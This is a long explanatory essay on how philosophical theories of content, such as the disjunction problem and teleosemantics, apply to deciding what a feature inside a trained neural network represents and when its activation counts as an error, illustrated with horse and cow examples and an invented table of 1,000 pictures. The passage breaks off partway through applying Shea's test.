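# When a feature of a trained neural network misrepresents its input

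## What is in dispute when a feature responds to the wrong input?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task, such as naming the animal in a photograph, by adjusting a large set of numbers over many examples. Researchers who look inside a trained network often find internal states that each respond to one recognisable kind of thing, and they call these states features. Suppose a network that sorts animal pictures has a feature that becomes active when the picture shows a horse, and this feature also becomes active for a photograph of a cow in a field at night. Something seems to have gone wrong, but it is hard to say what.

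On the error reading, the feature represents horses and the picture contains no horse, so the activation is a mistake, which philosophers call a misrepresentation. On the broad-content reading, the feature represents something like "horse, or cow at night". The picture meets that condition, and the only mistake is the researcher's label, "horse". On the misuse reading, the feature is also correct, but another part of the network makes a mistake. For example, the feature may represent a large four-legged outline, which the picture does contain, and later parts of the network wrongly treat that outline as proof of a horse.

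All of these readings fit the same record of which pictures activate the feature and how strongly. They differ on the feature's content, that is, what it represents and hence when its activation is correct. The difference matters to anyone who inspects features to find out what a network is doing, because the feature's label is accurate and the network made an error if the error reading is right, whereas the label is misleading and the network worked as usual if the broad-content reading is right.

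### Internal states and what they represent

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the pixels and the last layer gives a probability for each label. Between them, early layers may detect edges while later ones respond to parts of objects and larger structures (Landau and Keren, 2026, *The Concept of Representation in ML*).

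Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number computed from the network's output on each example that is larger the worse the answer. A common loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. On a picture of a horse, the loss is about 0.11 if the network gives "horse" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gives 0.1. The training procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers it, and goes on to the next examples. In this standard arrangement, the loss depends only on the output and the correct label. There is no set of correct answers for checking the horse feature itself, so its content is open to dispute in a way that the correctness of the output is not.

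Researchers use the word "feature" in more than one sense. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, call the notion "central yet elusive" in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks by finding the mechanisms inside them. Early work looked at single neurons, but many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers now look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed weighting of many neurons, and the feature is active to the degree that the weighted sum of their activations is high. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists both uses, along with a third in which features are the components of a circuit inside the network.

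The word "feature" also has a worse ambiguity, which cuts across that list. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use it sometimes for an internal component of the network and sometimes for a property of the input, such as being a curve or having a positive sentiment. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation (the internal state that does the representing) from its content (what it represents). The horse case shows why this distinction is necessary. "The horse feature is present" is true of the cow photograph if it means that the internal state is active, and false if it means that the picture shows a horse. The error reading requires the state to be present and the property to be missing, so someone who conflates the two cannot state it. From here on, "feature" means only the internal state,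 and the "horse" in "horse feature" is a convenient label that leaves the content open.

A feature that responds to the wrong input raises the question of what makes it represent one thing rather than another. Williams and colleagues, discussing a similar example, ask what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

### The disjunction problem

In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1984) showed what is wrong with the obvious answer that a feature represents whatever it occurs with. On this view, an activation is about horses because horses cause it, or at least because the two reliably occur together. The following version of his argument uses the horse and the cow in place of his letters.

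1. A feature represents the kind of thing with which its activations are causally correlated. Horses activate this feature, so it represents horses.
2. Occasionally something else activates it. Fodor calls such activations "wild". It is tempting to say that the wild ones are the misrepresentations, since they have the content "horse" and no horse brought them about.
3. But wild activations have causes too. Here the cause is a cow at night, which is just as sufficient for the activation as a horse is.
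4. The feature therefore correlates better with "horse or cow at night" than with "horse" or with "cow at night".
5. By step 1, the feature represents "horse or cow at night".
6. The cow at night meets that condition. The activation is correct, and the supposed error has disappeared.

To illustrate step 4, suppose that out of 1,000 pictures, 100 show horses and 10 show cows at night, and the feature is active on exactly those 110. The feature is wrong ten times if it represents "horse" and never wrong if it represents "horse or cow at night". Mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, is about 0.42 bits between the feature and "horse" and about 0.50 bits between the feature and "horse or cow at night", which is the most this feature could carry about anything. A researcher who assigns content by the best correlation therefore has to choose "horse or cow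 at night", and has to add another alternative each time the feature responds to something unexpected. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several disciplines, likewise concludes that the idea that representing is merely carrying information gives no basis for attributing any error to misrepresentation.

Robert Cummins argues in *Covariance II*, a chapter of his book on mental representation, that any cause becomes reliable once one describes the situation in enough detail. This is an objection to discounting the cow as an unreliable cause. If a particular cat in particular circumstances triggers someone's "dog" state, then that cat reliably does so in those circumstances. People also make some mistakes systematically, such as taking every shrew for a mouse. The objection is stronger for networks than for people, because an ordinary trained classifier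 computes the same activations whenever it receives the same image.

Fred Dretske proposed another solution, in which a learning period fixes the content. A state represents whatever it is correlated with through the teacher's training, and later activations with other causes are false. Fodor first objects that no principled line separates learning from what comes after. That objection is weaker for a network whose engineers freeze its weights on a known date. His main objection applies to such a network too. If a cow at night had turned up during training, it would have activated the feature then too. So if we count what would have happened as well as what did, training correlated the feature with the disjunction all along. Dretske could answer that the teacher would have corrected the response to the cow. Fodor thinks this reply undermines the theory, because the content would then depend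 on what the teacher intended, and intentions are themselves states with content, which is what the theory set out to explain.

Appealing to normal conditions does not solve the problem on its own either. The proposal is that only horses activate the feature in good light, and that what activates it at night does not count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that it is then unclear why the state should mean "horse" rather than "horse in good light". Even if it does mean "horse" by day, a further argument is needed to show that it keeps that meaning at night.

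In 1987, Fodor proposed a way to explain error using causes alone. On his account, a person's "mouse" state means "mouse" because shrews activate it only because mice do, whereas mice would still activate it if the person learned to tell shrews apart. Cummins replies that this asymmetry comes from treating the two cases differently. If a mousy look stopped activating the state, neither animal would activate it. If one animal stopped looking mousy, only that animal would stop activating it. The asymmetry appears only when one imagines the first change for mice and the second for shrews. Cummins admits that he has no decisive argument against a defender who accepts this, so a purely causal theory has not been proved impossible. The argument does establish that plain correlation always favours the broad-content reading, however much data one collects, and that causal theories which try to avoid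 this need an extra principle that philosophers have not agreed on.

### Functions that go unperformed

Fodor noticed that we have firm intuitions about error in some cases and none in others. If a thermometer has air in its tube, we readily call its reading wrong. The diameter of a coin in somebody's pocket also varies with temperature, but nothing settles whether it represents the temperature of the air or of the owner's body, and no diameter is a mistake. Unlike the coin, the thermometer is for something. But its purpose comes from the people who made it, so it can't help explain where content comes from in the first place. A heart is a more promising example, because it is for pumping blood although nobody intended it to be.

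Function-based theories of content, also called teleological or teleosemantic theories, use the function of a state to explain how it can misrepresent. On the usual account, the function of a part is the effect for which selection favoured parts of that type. The heart's function is to pump, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping helped ancestral animals survive and so helps explain why there are hearts. A part can have a function and fail to perform it. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can no longer secrete any. Similarly, a state may have the function of being active when a horse is present, and so represent horses, but also become active in front of a cow. The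 cow is then one of the state's causes but not part of its content, because the state does not have the function of responding to cows.

Appealing to function makes error possible, which correlation could not do, but it does not by itself show that the response to the cow is an error. The feature's function may be to respond to a certain outline, in which case a function-based theory will support the broad-content or the misuse reading. Versions of the theory also disagree about whether the function depends on the part of the system that produces the state or on the parts that use it, and it is an open question whether training gives single features functions at all. The comparison with a stopped heart is also inexact, because the heart has broken down, whereas every unit in the network computed exactly what its weights determine when the feature responded to the cow. A better comparison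 is with a healthy heart in a body that has lost too much blood, which fails to perform its function because the circumstances are wrong.

### The problem inside interpretability

In their LessWrong dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (2025), johnswentworth and Petersen apply this argument to interpretability. They claim that most work in the field looks for correlations and so inherits the disjunction problem. A researcher looking for the horse feature searches for a direction that is active if and only if horses are somehow involved. But if the network is sometimes wrong about horses, its real horse feature will fail that test, since it will be active on some cows and inactive on some horses. The researcher will then discard it or label it polysemantic. In the case they imagine, the feature has one meaning and makes mistakes, and it appears to have several meanings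 only because the researcher counts every activation as correct. They suggest asking what training optimised the feature for, as well as what it does.

The dialogue reports no experiment. It establishes that some polysemantic features may be features that represent one thing but sometimes activate in error, but it doesn't show how many are. The argument also needs a limit on what counts as an error, because otherwise a researcher could describe a feature that responds equally to horses and tractors as a horse feature that is often wrong. The description of the field as mostly correlative is also a little harsh. As Williams and colleagues note, researchers often intervene on a component, by deleting it or setting its activation to a chosen value, to see how the network's behaviour changes. Such an experiment may show that the horse feature pushes the output towards "horse". That is evidence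 about how the network uses the feature, though a feature for "horse or cow at night" could push the output in the same direction.

Johnswentworth presents the appeal to function as one possible way of tackling the problem, but does not call it the right one. Petersen wonders whether an image classifier that labels a raccoon as a cat misrepresents anything except by a standard that people apply to it. Petersen also wonders whether a language model that produces a false sentence has gone wrong by its own standard, if that standard is predicting the next word.

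### Wrong outputs and wrong internal states

Real networks fail in ways that raise the same question as the philosopher's example of the cow at night. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it, such as a photograph of a horse with a faint pattern of changed pixels that the network labels "truck". An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that was absent from the training data or very rare in it, as the cow at night would be if every training picture were taken in daytime. A spurious correlate is a property that accompanies the right answer in the training data but doesn't make it right, such as the grass behind most photographed cows.

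People usually notice these failures because the output is wrong, which is easy to establish when, for example, the network labels a cow "horse". The claim that a feature inside the network misrepresented the picture is a separate one, and either error can occur without the other. The horse feature may be active on the cow while a feature for horns outweighs it, so the network answers "cow" despite an internal mistake, if it was one. Or every feature may be correct, but the last layer may weigh them badly and produce a wrong answer, as on the misuse reading.

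Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine a network whose workings nearly match a simple circuit, one variable of which stands for two shapes being the same. On a pair of inputs where the match fails, they find it natural to say that the relevant part of the network misrepresents the two as the same, and that this helps explain why the network gives the wrong label. But this verdict depends on the choice of circuit. A more complicated circuit, with a variable for "the same, or one of these confusable pairs", would match the network on that pair too, and the network would then not count as misrepresenting it. This is the disjunction problem again. Since the complicated circuit fits better, a reason for preferring the simple one has to come from something other than fit.

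## Can training give a single feature a function?

Appealing to function can help explain why a horse feature misrepresents a cow at night only if the feature has a function. Hearts got their function over many generations in which some animals left more offspring than others. A feature develops within a single network as training adjusts the network in small steps. So it isn't obvious that features have functions in the same sense, or that a single feature has one apart from the network around it.

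### What a selected function requires

The usual account of function, which philosophers call the selected effects theory, holds that a trait's function is the effect for which selection recently favoured it. The philosopher Justin Garson illustrates the theory with zebra stripes. Biting flies avoid landing on striped surfaces, so striped zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones, which is partly why zebras have stripes now. Stripes have the function of deterring flies only if zebras once varied in their stripes and the effect on flies influenced which of them bred. A zebra's stripes have this function because of that history, even if their present condition prevents them from performing it.

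Features have no offspring, so the theory in this form gives them no functions. Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, doesn't require offspring. He defines a thing's function as the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or differential retention in a population, where retention means that one thing outlasts another. Neurons don't reproduce, but some persist longer than others because of what they do. An infant may find that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a soft one, and keep the piercing cry for that reason. Garson argues that the traditional theory gained support because it explains why traits exist and how they can malfunction, and that his version explains both without arbitrarily limiting functions to things that copy themselves.

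Critics object that this theory gives functions to too many things. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet resisting erosion is not the function of a rock's hardness, and a rock that crumbles has not malfunctioned. Garson first replied that selection requires a population, meaning at least a group whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and that rocks on a beach do not form one. But rocks that smash into one another in a rockfall do affect one another's chances. Garson now accepts that adequately answering the philosopher Peter Schulte's version of the objection requires a substantive revision of the theory. Outlasting rivals in a group is therefore not enough to give something a function.

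### Gradient descent as selection

Gradient descent is the training procedure that shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe it as a kind of artificial selection. On their account, weight configurations that reduce prediction error tend to remain, as traits that raise fitness do, and a configuration's function comes from its role in reducing the loss. They see a crucial difference in that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes weights in a chosen direction. But they think this doesn't matter for function-based theories, because either process gives a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) also counts gradient descent as selection despite its directed variation, and compares it to selective breeding.

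A mathematical result supports the comparison between training and natural selection. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) considers a single network whose weights undergo small random changes, each kept with a probability that depends on how it affects the loss. In the limit of very small changes, this process is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added, and its average over many runs is plain gradient descent. Random mutation and selection can therefore take a network along the same path as gradient descent, without a population of networks. However, the result concerns the path of the weights, and a theory that makes functions depend on history can still distinguish two histories that lead to the same weights.

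If selection needs a population, that population may be inside the network. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random initial weights as the variation, from which gradient descent strengthens patterns that reduce error and weakens the rest. These patterns affect each other's growth. Suppose a feature feeds only the "horse" output. With the logarithmic loss, the correction to that feature on a picture of a horse is proportional to the gap between the network's probability for "horse" and 1. The gap is 0.9 when the probability is 0.1, and 0.1 when the probability is 0.9. A feature that raises the probability early therefore reduces the corrections that would have strengthened competing features.

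There is also direct evidence that some components outlast others. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network first memorised its training examples, getting all of them right but doing poorly on new ones. Over some 10,000 passes through the data it developed a general method, and the memorising components then disappeared. This looks more like Garson's neurons than like rocks, because the general method lasted through its effect on the network's answers, whereas a rock's hardness preserves only the rock itself.

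### Credit for a single feature

One objection is that training may give a function only to an arrangement of features, because the loss is one number computed from the output of the whole network. Suppose one feature responds to horses and tractors, another responds only to tractors, and the later weights subtract the second activation from the first. The network recognises horses perfectly although neither feature is for recognising horses, and selection favoured the arrangement as a whole. Goldstein and Levinstein attribute functions to weight configurations, which leaves open whether the parts of a configuration have functions too.

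If this objection worked, hearts would have no functions either, because an animal also lives or dies as a whole. Hearts have functions because differences between hearts made a difference to which animals survived. So what matters is whether training responds to the difference that one feature makes. The chain rule, the rule of calculus for effects that pass through intermediate steps, shows that it does. Let *w* be the weights coming into the feature, *a*ₙ its activation on training example *n*, and ℓₙ the loss on that example. With the feature's outgoing connections held fixed, the gradient of the total loss *L* is

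∂*L*/∂*w* = Σₙ (∂ℓₙ/∂*a*ₙ) × (∂*a*ₙ/∂*w*)

For each example, training multiplies the rate at which the loss changes with the feature's activation by the rate at which that activation changes with the feature's incoming weights. It adds up these products over the examples and moves the weights in the direction opposite to the sum.

Suppose a feature adds up two inputs, one for a large four-legged outline and one for a mane, and is active on two training pictures, one of a horse, which has both properties, and one of a cow, which has only the outline. More activation would lower the loss on the horse at a rate of 0.4 and raise the loss on the cow at a rate of 0.3. The gradient is then −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1 for the outline weight and −0.4 + 0 = −0.4 for the mane weight. The next step raises the mane weight four times as much as the outline weight, and the feature's response to the horse grows five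 times as much as its response to the cow. Training supplies no correct answer for the feature itself, but the feature's correction still depends on its own effects, which researchers call credit assignment. Another feature in the same network may therefore receive the opposite correction at the same step.

This answers the claim that training acts only on the whole. It does not prove that the feature has the function of doing what training adjusted it to do, for several reasons:

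- The comparison is a calculation. Stripeless zebras existed and did worse, but no network with a slightly stronger horse feature ever ran. Anyone who thinks selection needs real variants will say that training imitated selection without carrying it out.
- Credit depends on the rest of the network at that moment. If the later weights change, activity that lowered the loss early in training may raise it later. And once the subtraction of tractors works, the loss on tractors is near its minimum, so almost no correction reaches the feature that responds to them.
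- A function is supposed to explain why the trait is there. A correction explains only a small change, which may have come on top of a response that the random initial weights already produced.
- The calculation is straightforward for a neuron. For a direction that overlaps with other directions, the credit depends on which of the others one holds fixed.

The worry about explanation has a partial answer when engineers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. When training with plain gradient descent settles, the shrinking balances the gradient updates, so that λ*w* = −∂*L*/∂*w*, where λ is the strength of the decay. Each of the feature's incoming weights is then proportional to the gradient that sustains it. If the feature's activity stopped affecting the loss, these weights would decay toward zero. The feature therefore persists because of what it does,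 which is close to Garson's differential retention.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, offers a way to avoid this difficulty by assigning functions primarily to a system's outputs. An output is a function of the system if the system produces it robustly, in varied conditions, and if evolution, learning from feedback or the survival of an organism has stabilised it. To illustrate learning, he uses an experiment in which people learned where to reach on a screen by gaining points for touching one circle and losing points for touching another. An internal state then gets its content from how it helps to explain the system's success. The horse feature would therefore only need to help produce an output that training had stabilised, such as answering "horse" to horses, and wouldn't need a separately selected function.

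### Whether function presupposes use

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) grants that selection involves no representation. But Wu argues that function-based theories apply only to states that the rest of the system already uses as guides. If so, the theories can explain which content a representation has but not how a system first comes to have representations. Wu does not claim that the theories are wrong about content, and applies the same criticism to several rival accounts of the mind.

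Neural networks allow a partial reply. At the start of training the later weights are random, but they already carry the feature's activation to the output, so the chain rule can assign credit to the feature from the first step. The activation only has to affect the output, and no later part has to treat it as being about horses. Training then shapes the feature and the parts that use it together, so organised use can develop in a network that began with none. Wu could accept this and still deny that training produces a representation in the demanding sense, which requires that an error count as a failure within the system's own organisation and not just by an observer's standard. A selected function supplies a standard that doesn't depend on an observer, but that standard comes from the network's history, and the network need not detect the error when the feature responds to a cow at night.

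### By-products of training

Even if training can give features functions, some features have none. If a unit's activation never affects the loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to that activation is always zero, so the unit's incoming weights keep their random initial values unless weight decay removes them. Such a unit may happen to respond to horses, and a researcher who found the correlation could label it a horse feature. But training would have given it no standard by which its response to a cow could be an error.

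Features that training did shape also have side effects, because the same weights determine the response to every picture. If we remove the cow from the two-picture example, both gradients become −0.4 and both weights rise equally. The feature's response to cows then grows considerably, although no cow influenced it. This response is a by-product, which counts against saying that the feature has the function of responding to cows. It doesn't yet make the response an error, since the sound of a heartbeat is also a by-product and a heart that makes it is not malfunctioning. Shea adds that a benefit doesn't create a function either if there is no systematic reason for it. A response to cows that happened to help once would therefore remain a side effect.

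### Functions that come from designers

Engineers also have purposes for their networks. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a credit-scoring network and note that the same initial program, given other training data, could have become a program for assessing political affiliation. This makes it plausible that the network's purpose comes at least partly from training. However, they list the designers' intentions, whatever counts as the system's own survival, and the goals of humans and AI taken together as possible sources of an AI system's functions, and do not argue for any of them.

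Shea counts deliberate design as a source of function. For example, someone could build a robot to find a power source and use the energy to blow itself up, an outcome that no feedback would stabilise. But he sets design aside when explaining where content ultimately comes from, because a designer's intention already has content. Design also explains little about single features, because engineers who intend the network to name animals usually intend nothing in particular for a neuron in the middle of it.

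Garson's view of artificial selection suggests that a feature can get its function from training and not from its designers' intentions, even though engineers choose the loss and supply the labels. On this view, minds may take part in a selection process, but the resulting function consists in what the process favoured. This would answer the objection that functions from training are really designers' functions, which is similar to a problem Fodor raised for Dretske's appeal to a teacher. For example, if engineers wanted a network that recognises horses, but the people who prepared the data labelled most donkeys "horse" by mistake, training adjusted the feature to respond to donkeys as well. The engineers' intentions would then support the error reading for a donkey, while the history of corrections would support the broad-content reading.

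### Several stages of training

Many networks are pretrained on a large general dataset and then fine-tuned on a narrower task. Suppose a veterinary practice takes a network that learned to name animals and fine-tunes it to pick out pictures of animals that need a large-animal vet. Activity of the horse feature on a cow raised the loss in pretraining but lowers it in fine-tuning, because cows and horses both need a large-animal vet. A third stage might use reinforcement learning, in which the network chooses which vet to send and receives a numerical reward based on the owner's rating, instead of being given a correct answer. The corrections might then favour activity on whichever animals have owners who tend to give high ratings.

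Garson discusses the same kind of conflict in biology. The brain's reward system may have an evolved function of pursuing food and sex but a learned function of pursuing cocaine. He finds this consequence of his theory interesting and points out that the traditional theory also allows such conflicts, because selection among individuals can oppose selection among groups. Shea also accepts that functions can diverge, as when a rat learns to press a lever that stimulates its brain but does nothing for its survival, though he thinks representational explanations have less merit in such cases. On these views, the horse feature's response to a cow could be an error relative to the function it got from pretraining but correct relative to the one it got from fine-tuning.

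On the traditional theory, function depends on recent selection, so the last stage of training might decide a feature's function, but only if that stage acted on the feature. Engineers often freeze the early layers during fine-tuning, and a frozen feature receives no corrections. It keeps its earlier function while later layers come to use it for another purpose, and the misuse reading fits this case naturally.

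Philosophers disagree about whether pretraining gives language models the right kind of function. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains that a function-based theory needs functions directed at things in the world, and representations of the world that help to fulfil them. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), next-word prediction is a doubtful source of such functions. Fine-tuning on human ratings is a better one, because whether an answer deserves a good rating can depend on whether it is true. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be a means of predicting text. Some grasp of physics, for example, would help a model continue a physics textbook. Credit assignment supports their reply for single features. Training corrects a feature according to what it contributes, so that contribution can be its function even if it is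 only a means to prediction. Similarly, a heart has the function of pumping, although selection favoured pumping only because it helped animals to reproduce. But the feature may contribute information about physics textbooks rather than about physics.

### The same weights without the history

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling an exact physical copy of a living person. This Swampman behaves like the original but has no evolutionary or personal past, so a theory that bases functions on history implies that his internal states have no content. Many philosophers find that hard to believe. Similarly, a random number generator could happen to produce exactly the weights of the trained animal classifier. Both networks would activate the same feature for the cow at night and give the same answer. If functions come from training, only the trained network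 could be making an error, and nobody could discover this by inspecting weights and activations. An ordinary copy of the trained network differs from the randomly generated one because its weights result from training.

Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled contents at first. As Landau and Keren explain, he holds that contents can arise once Swampman interacts with his surroundings and feedback stabilises some of his behaviour. This reply works less well for the accidental network because Swampman starts learning at once, whereas engineers may leave the network's weights frozen. If they do, the network receives no such feedback and may never acquire contents, however long it sorts pictures correctly.

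One could try to avoid this result by defining the feature's function as whatever further training would preserve. Shea rejects such forward-looking functions because far too many effects would be stabilised in some circumstances or other, and because an effect that has not happened yet cannot explain why a system behaves as it does now. The first problem is especially serious for a network, because further training on naming animals would weaken the feature's response to cows, while further training for the veterinary practice would strengthen it.

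## How do the main function-based theories decide what a feature represents?

Suppose training has given the horse feature a function. Philosophers who agree that content depends on function disagree about how, and their usual test case is a frog. Some cells in a frog's visual system respond to small, dark, moving things, and their signal makes the frog flick out its tongue. In a pond, most small, dark, moving things are flies. But if an experimenter rolls a pellet past the frog, the frog snaps at that too.

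The frog's signal was false if it represents flies or food, but true if it represents small, dark, moving things, in which case the frog was just unlucky. The history of selection does not obviously settle which it represents. In a pond without pellets, a frog whose signal meant "food" would snap on the same occasions as a frog whose signal meant "food or pellet", and would do no better. Fodor used the frog to argue that function does not determine what a signal represents, so the disjunction problem returns. Philosophers have responded with rules about which part of the history fixes the content, but these rules lead to different conclusions about the pellet.

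### What the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan's rule starts from how a system uses a signal. On her account, a representation passes from a producer, which generates it, to a consumer, which responds to it, and selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. For example, a beaver slaps its tail on the water and other beavers dive. Diving wastes energy unless there is danger, so the splash represents danger at that place and time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her theory, one finds the content of a signal as follows:

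1. Find the consumer's function, meaning the effect that explains why consumers of that type spread or survived.
2. Ask how earlier consumers achieved that effect on the occasions that mattered for their survival. Millikan calls this the "Normal" way, with a capital letter, and it need not be what usually happens.
3. Ask what the signal had to correspond to on those occasions for the consumer to succeed in that way. This is the signal's content.

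The frog's consumer is the system that aims and moves the tongue. Its function is to provide food, which it did in the past because there was food where the signal indicated. The signal therefore represents frog food at that place, and it is false when the object there is a pellet.

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives a similar but more compact rule. Suppose a consumer whose purpose is to achieve an end E responds to a state R with behaviour B. Then R represents C, the condition that ensures that B achieves E. R is in error whenever it occurs without C, whatever caused it. Papineau illustrates this with imaginary vervet monkeys that give their eagle alarm so readily that clouds and aeroplanes cause the vast majority of the calls. The call would still mean "eagle", even though most calls would be false, because looking up brings a benefit only when there is an eagle. The habit could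 survive because a needless glance does little harm, while missing an eagle may be fatal.

This rule needs a definite end, but the frog's tongue serves several. Catching a fly gets it into the stomach, which gets nutrients into the blood, which helps the frog to reproduce. So the signal might represent a stomach filler or a reproduction enhancer. Papineau replies that each part of an animal has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is there to produce. A heart's specific function is to pump, so if the blood carries no oxygen, the fault may be in the lungs. Likewise, the prey-catching system has performed its function once it has caught a flying insect, even if the frog can't swallow. He concludes that the signal represents a flying insect. Millikan, who says it represents "frog food", agrees with him about the pellet but not about a scrap of meat dangling from a thread,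 which is food but not an insect.

Millikan's rule may also put too much into the content. Karen Neander objected that it makes the frog's signal represent uninfected food with no crow nearby, because catching a fly would not have helped the frog if the fly carried a disease or a crow was near. Millikan replied that the frog's visual system, which produces the signal, could have the function of signalling uninfected food only if it were sensitive to something that carried information about infection, and it isn't. Oxygen and gravity raise a similar worry, since the frog needs both. Some interpreters exclude them from the content because they are present whether or not the signal occurs.

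### What the producer responds to

Neander's own theory bases content on the producer. A sensory system, she holds, has the function of going into certain states in response to certain causes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's statement of the theory, a state R represents C if it meets two conditions:

- Selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C.
- If selection also favoured responding to something nearer in the causal chain, such as the light that C reflects, it did so because this was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

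The second condition rules out patterns of light as what the frog's signal represents, and the first rules out food. Whether a fly is nutritious has no effect on the frog's eye, so no frog was ever sensitive to nutrition and selection cannot have favoured that sensitivity. Selection favoured a response to things that look small and dark and move, because such things were nutritious often enough. The signal therefore represents a small, dark, moving thing, and is true of the pellet. It would be false of something large and looming, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

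Neander bases her case on research on toads, which catch prey in much the same way. Egan's *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* describes a class of cells in the toad's midbrain that directly triggers the turn towards prey. These cells respond to a worm-like shape, which has a constant width and moves along its longest axis. They don't respond to prey that lacks these features, so "prey" is a poor description of what they are sensitive to. Egan thinks this should end the dispute among function-based theories in Neander's favour. But she adds that biologists explain the toad's behaviour by what the cells respond to now and what they do in later processing, without using the cells' history of selection.

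Shea replies to Neander that these biologists want to know how a toad manages to track prey, and that this question assumes a gap between what the toad represents and how it detects prey. Limiting contents to what an animal can discriminate also makes failure hard to explain. A toad that moves to a place full of little black things that aren't flies will go hungry. If it represents them only as little black things, its representations are all true, so it is hard to use them to explain why it goes hungry.

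### What explains success at the task

Shea gives functions primarily to a system's outputs, and he calls these task functions. An internal state correlates with many conditions. On his theory, it represents the condition whose correlation with it plays an "unmediated" role in explaining how the system performs its task functions. The frog's signal correlates with little black things, but this explains how the frog gets fed only if we add that little black things tend to be nutritious flying objects. The signal's correlation with nutritious flying objects explains it without that addition. The signal therefore represents nutritious flying objects, and it is false when a pellet causes it.

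Shea accepts that this rule doesn't choose between "flying insect" and "flying nutritious object", and thinks that such a simple system should have somewhat indeterminate contents. The rule does count against arbitrary disjunctions, because they seldom figure in good causal explanations. It also doesn't favour whatever best explains the pattern in the animal's input. He imagines a rainforest frog that spawns in small pools, nearly all of them inside pitcher plants, and finds the plants by their look and smell. Spawning succeeds because of the water, and a pool outside a pitcher plant would do just as well, so the frog represents water and not the plant.

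He also offers a fallible test, which is to imagine the correlation between the state and some condition getting stronger or weaker, and ask how much the system's success would change. The best candidate for the content is the condition for which a stronger correlation would help most and a weaker one would hurt most.

### An invented set of 1,000 pictures

An invented example shows what these rules imply for a network. A classifier trains on 1,000 pictures of horses and cows, including a few of cows at night, and one of its features is active as follows.

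| Pictures | Number | Feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Horses by day | 450 | 445 |
| Horses at night | 50 | 45 |
| Cows by day | 490 | 10 |
| Cows at night | 10 | 8 |

If the feature represents "horse", it is right on 972 pictures (490 horses that activate it and 482 cows that don't). If it represents "horse or cow at night", it is right on 978 (498 that activate it and 480 that don't). As in the earlier example, the disjunction fits better, with a correlation coefficient of about 0.956 against 0.944 for "horse". But the table of activations doesn't show that each of the 18 activations on cows raised the loss by pushing the output towards "horse" when the correct label was "cow".

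Applying Papineau's rule requires an assumption about the later layers. The simplest is that the network answers "horse" when the feature is active and "cow" when it is inactive, and that training gave the later layers the function of producing the correct label. The behaviour is then answering "horse", the end is a correct label, and the behaviour is sure to achieve that end if the picture shows a horse. So the feature represents horses, and its activations on the eight cows at night are errors. Millikan's rule gives the same result, since a horse was present on all 490 occasions when the answer "horse" was correct. Answering "horse" to a cow at night never succeeded, so cows at night do not help explain why training kept this arrangement.

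Training left the response to cows in place even though it raised the loss. Suppose, for simplicity, that each activation on a horse lowered the loss by as much as each activation on a cow raised it. At night, 45 activations helped and 8 did harm. If the earlier layers could not separate the two animals in the dark, weakening the response would have raised the loss overall. The response to cows persisted because the response to horses lowered the loss by more, and the monkeys' false alarms persisted for a similar reason.

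Neander's theory needs less from the later layers, which only have to use the feature in some way that affects the loss, so that training can favour one response over another. The important assumption is that the earlier layers activate the feature when a picture shows a large four-legged outline with no visible patches. Ten of the cows have plain coats, and darkness hides the patches of eight more. If the assumption holds, training favoured a response to this kind of outline, so the feature represents the outline and is correct about all eight cows at night. As on the broad-content reading, the activation is no error, but the content is not "horse or cow at night". The mistake occurs when the later layers turn an outline into the answer "horse", as on the misuse reading.

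That verdict is less secure than the one on the frog, because being a horse affects an animal's outline, whereas being nutritious doesn't affect how a fly looks. One could therefore argue that training favoured responding to horses by means of the outline, just as the feature responds to the outline by means of pixels. Neander's second condition would then make the content "horse", and the eight activations would be errors. At night, however, the feature is active on 90 per cent of horses and 80 per cent of cows, so it hardly discriminates between them, and her theory ties content closely to what a system can discriminate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a dispute over whether the second condition fits her basic idea. The outline remains the more natural reading of her theory, though a defender could resist it.

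On Shea's theory, the network's task function is to give the correct label, which training stabilised and which the network does for a wide range of pictures. With the simple assumption about the later layers, it labels 972 pictures correctly. Now apply his test:

- If the feature correlated perfectly with horses, the network would label all 1,000 correctly.
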